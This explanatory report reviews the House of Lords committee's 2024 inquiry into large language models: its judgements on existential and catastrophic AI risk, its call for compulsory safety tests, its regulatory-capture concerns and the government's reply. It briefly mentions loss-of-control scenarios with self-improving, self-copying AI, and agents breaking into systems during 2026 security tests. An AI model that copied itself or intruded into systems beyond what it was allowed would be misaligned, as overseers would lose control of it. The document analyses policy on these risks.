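The committee discussed societal risks at the end of the chapter. It warned that biased models could entrench discrimination in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and that companies were competing to adopt them before adequate safeguards existed. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs an AI auditing firm, said many earlier systems had well-known bias problems but were still widely used. The committee also cited the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers on the evidence of faulty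 accounting software.

The inquiry was about language models, so the committee, like DSIT, said little about narrow systems. But it devoted a chapter to copyright, which the discussion paper had left out.

### Existential risk

The witnesses disagreed about existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those needed to pose such a threat. Stuart Russell thought language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and that he could not be certain it would take researchers more than 20 years to overcome this.

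The committee concluded that the chance of an existential disaster was remote. It thought it "almost certain" that none would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. It did not explain how it reached the ten-year judgement when the testimony was divided. Blunsom's answer was only about language models, so it doesn't rule out danger from later systems of a different kind.

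The risk chapter doesn't give probabilities for these phrases. On the security assessment's scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave at least a one in ten chance of an existential disaster within ten years. The committee can't have meant that, since it also called the chance remote. But it should have been more exact about its own estimate, given that it called other people's fears exaggerated.

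The word "exaggerated" comes from the executive summary. In the risk chapter, the committee only hoped that concern would decline as understanding improved, and said the government still had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

This is a judgement about likelihood, so it is an evidence criticism of anyone who thinks extinction is both probable and near. It doesn't contradict the discussion paper, which gave no probability. The committee also made a policy criticism, that existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

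### Catastrophic risk and compulsory tests

The committee took disasters short of extinction much more seriously. It would rate an attack that killed a million people as catastrophic, and it described three ways a catastrophe might happen. Someone might use a model to help release a biological or chemical agent, or to build far more destructive hacking tools. A model connected to the power or water supply might also fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to find the fault.

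The hacking scenario included AI systems that could improve themselves and, to some degree, copy themselves. DSIT had discussed self-copying under loss of control, so the committee did not dismiss everything under that heading, and anyone who quotes only the word "exaggerated" leaves this out.

The committee was most worried by the lack of warning signs. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists understood the warning signs for pandemics but had not worked them out for catastrophic AI risks. McDermid said aviation software was designed so that engineers could find faults quickly, but nobody could yet analyse language models like this. After a British air traffic control failure in 2014, engineers had found the bug within 45 minutes. Russell doubted that developers could solve the biggest problems by adding safeguards to a finished model. He pointed out that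 the nuclear industry had to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure was, which AI developers could not do.

The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the possible routes to catastrophe and their warning signs "as an immediate priority". It also recommended compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The government would see the results and have powers to suspend a model's release, order its recall or make websites take it down.

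At the time, ministers relied on voluntary agreements with a few companies, and the committee thought this naive as a long-term plan. The recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that the leaders who make such promises can suddenly be replaced. Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and it was unclear what officials could do if a company released a dangerous model anyway.

This criticism is about policy, and it shares the discussion paper's view of the science. DSIT had also written that there were no established safety standards, but it asked only for more research. The committee went further but did not fully solve the practical problem. It suggested choosing models by a combination of measures such as size, cost and ability, and left the Institute to work out what would count as a pass.

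### The narrow view of AI safety

The committee wrote that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", citing decisions from 2023. In April, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI and encourage the use of safe models. By November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and officials elsewhere in DSIT had taken over its work on public services and national capability. Ministers had also disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

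The list doesn't mention the October papers, so the criticism is of policy rather than the papers. In *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, Antoniou (2024) also described it as criticism of the government's emphasis.

McLean disagreed, saying the government's work remained balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. The committee acknowledged several programmes that supported her view, including one on fairness. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, admitted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. There is good evidence that ministers changed what they talked about and whom they consulted, but the committee did not show that they cut spending on other AI work to pay for safety.

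Campaigners had also accused the government of focusing too narrowly, but they mainly wanted it to deal with harms AI was already causing. The committee wanted more attention to those harms too, but was at least as worried that Britain would lose business and come to depend on foreign technology companies. Launching the report, Stowell warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

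### The warning about regulatory capture

The committee thought the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Companies might lobby for rules that kept out competitors, or officials without enough technical knowledge might come to depend on a small group of industry experts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, called regulatory capture "a very serious danger". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that large companies could use speculative claims about risk to gain protection from competition, though as an investor in technology companies it has its own reasons to oppose new rules.

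The committee criticised how the government takes advice, but it did not find that any company had captured DSIT or influenced the October papers. It looked at the investments of Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce and then the Institute, and saw no suggestion that they were linked to the change in policy. It still wanted more openness about how officials handled conflicts of interest, and more outside challenge to their proposals.

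### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Parliament published the *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (UK Government, 2024) on 2 May. In a covering letter, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed that balance was important but argued that the government's approach was already balanced. She pointed out that the government had put £1.5 billion into computing infrastructure and £100 million into the AI Safety Institute.

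The government partly met the committee's requests on risk. Officials were developing a register of AI risks, from bias to catastrophe, but Donelan did not promise to publish it. In its response, the government did not address the request for warning signs or say whether it thought existential fears were exaggerated. It accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for the most capable systems, but would not rush to legislate. In September 2026 Britain still had no law requiring the tests that the committee wanted.

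In its response, the government also said that the Institute's first tests would cover the risks set out in the discussion paper, under the same three headings. The paper was now guiding the work of a government body, although officials had published it with a warning that it was not government policy. Ministers did not drop loss of control, despite the committee's criticism.

Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's agreement with the committee on "the stakes, trends and overarching approach" but called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

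The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. Hansard's official record, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), shows that Stowell again asked for early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failures. She thought this especially important because AI agents were becoming more autonomous. But she thought the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities, and she wanted safety tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

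Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, praised the report but took the risk of extinction more seriously than the committee, which had told policymakers not to be distracted by it. Hansard records that he agreed an AI catastrophe was not imminent but argued that the risk "needs a regulatory response", and compared that response with the safeguards on medicine and defence.

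### The three-year outlook in 2026

The committee's three-year forecast runs until early 2027, so most of the period has passed. Its judgement that no existential disaster would happen has been right so far. This is weak evidence of good forecasting, because almost everyone, including most people who fear extinction, would have made the same prediction, and because there might have been no survivors to observe a wrong one.

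The committee's judgement on catastrophic risk has also held. No known AI incident in Britain has killed 1,000 people or caused tens of billions of pounds of damage. But the committee was right to keep the possibility open. In 2024 it wrote that agents able to move around the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks did not seem to exist yet, but that it couldn't rule out a sudden advance. By 2026 agents could do this, as their break-ins during security tests showed.

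Those break-ins also complicate the committee's finding that AI would mainly make existing crimes easier, and the security assessment's similar finding. The committee described a worst case for disinformation but did not predict that it would happen. It did not happen at the general election of July 2024, whose result was not seriously disputed. The committee also expected openly available models to spread quickly without overtaking the best closed ones, and they were still behind in autumn 2026.

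Nobody can check the ten-year judgement until 2034. It relied partly on the limits of 2023 models, and the limit Russell stressed, their inability to carry out long plans, has become much less severe. An agent that can work for many hours on a software task is still far from a threat to humanity, but the committee would now have less reason to be so confident about the rest of the ten years.
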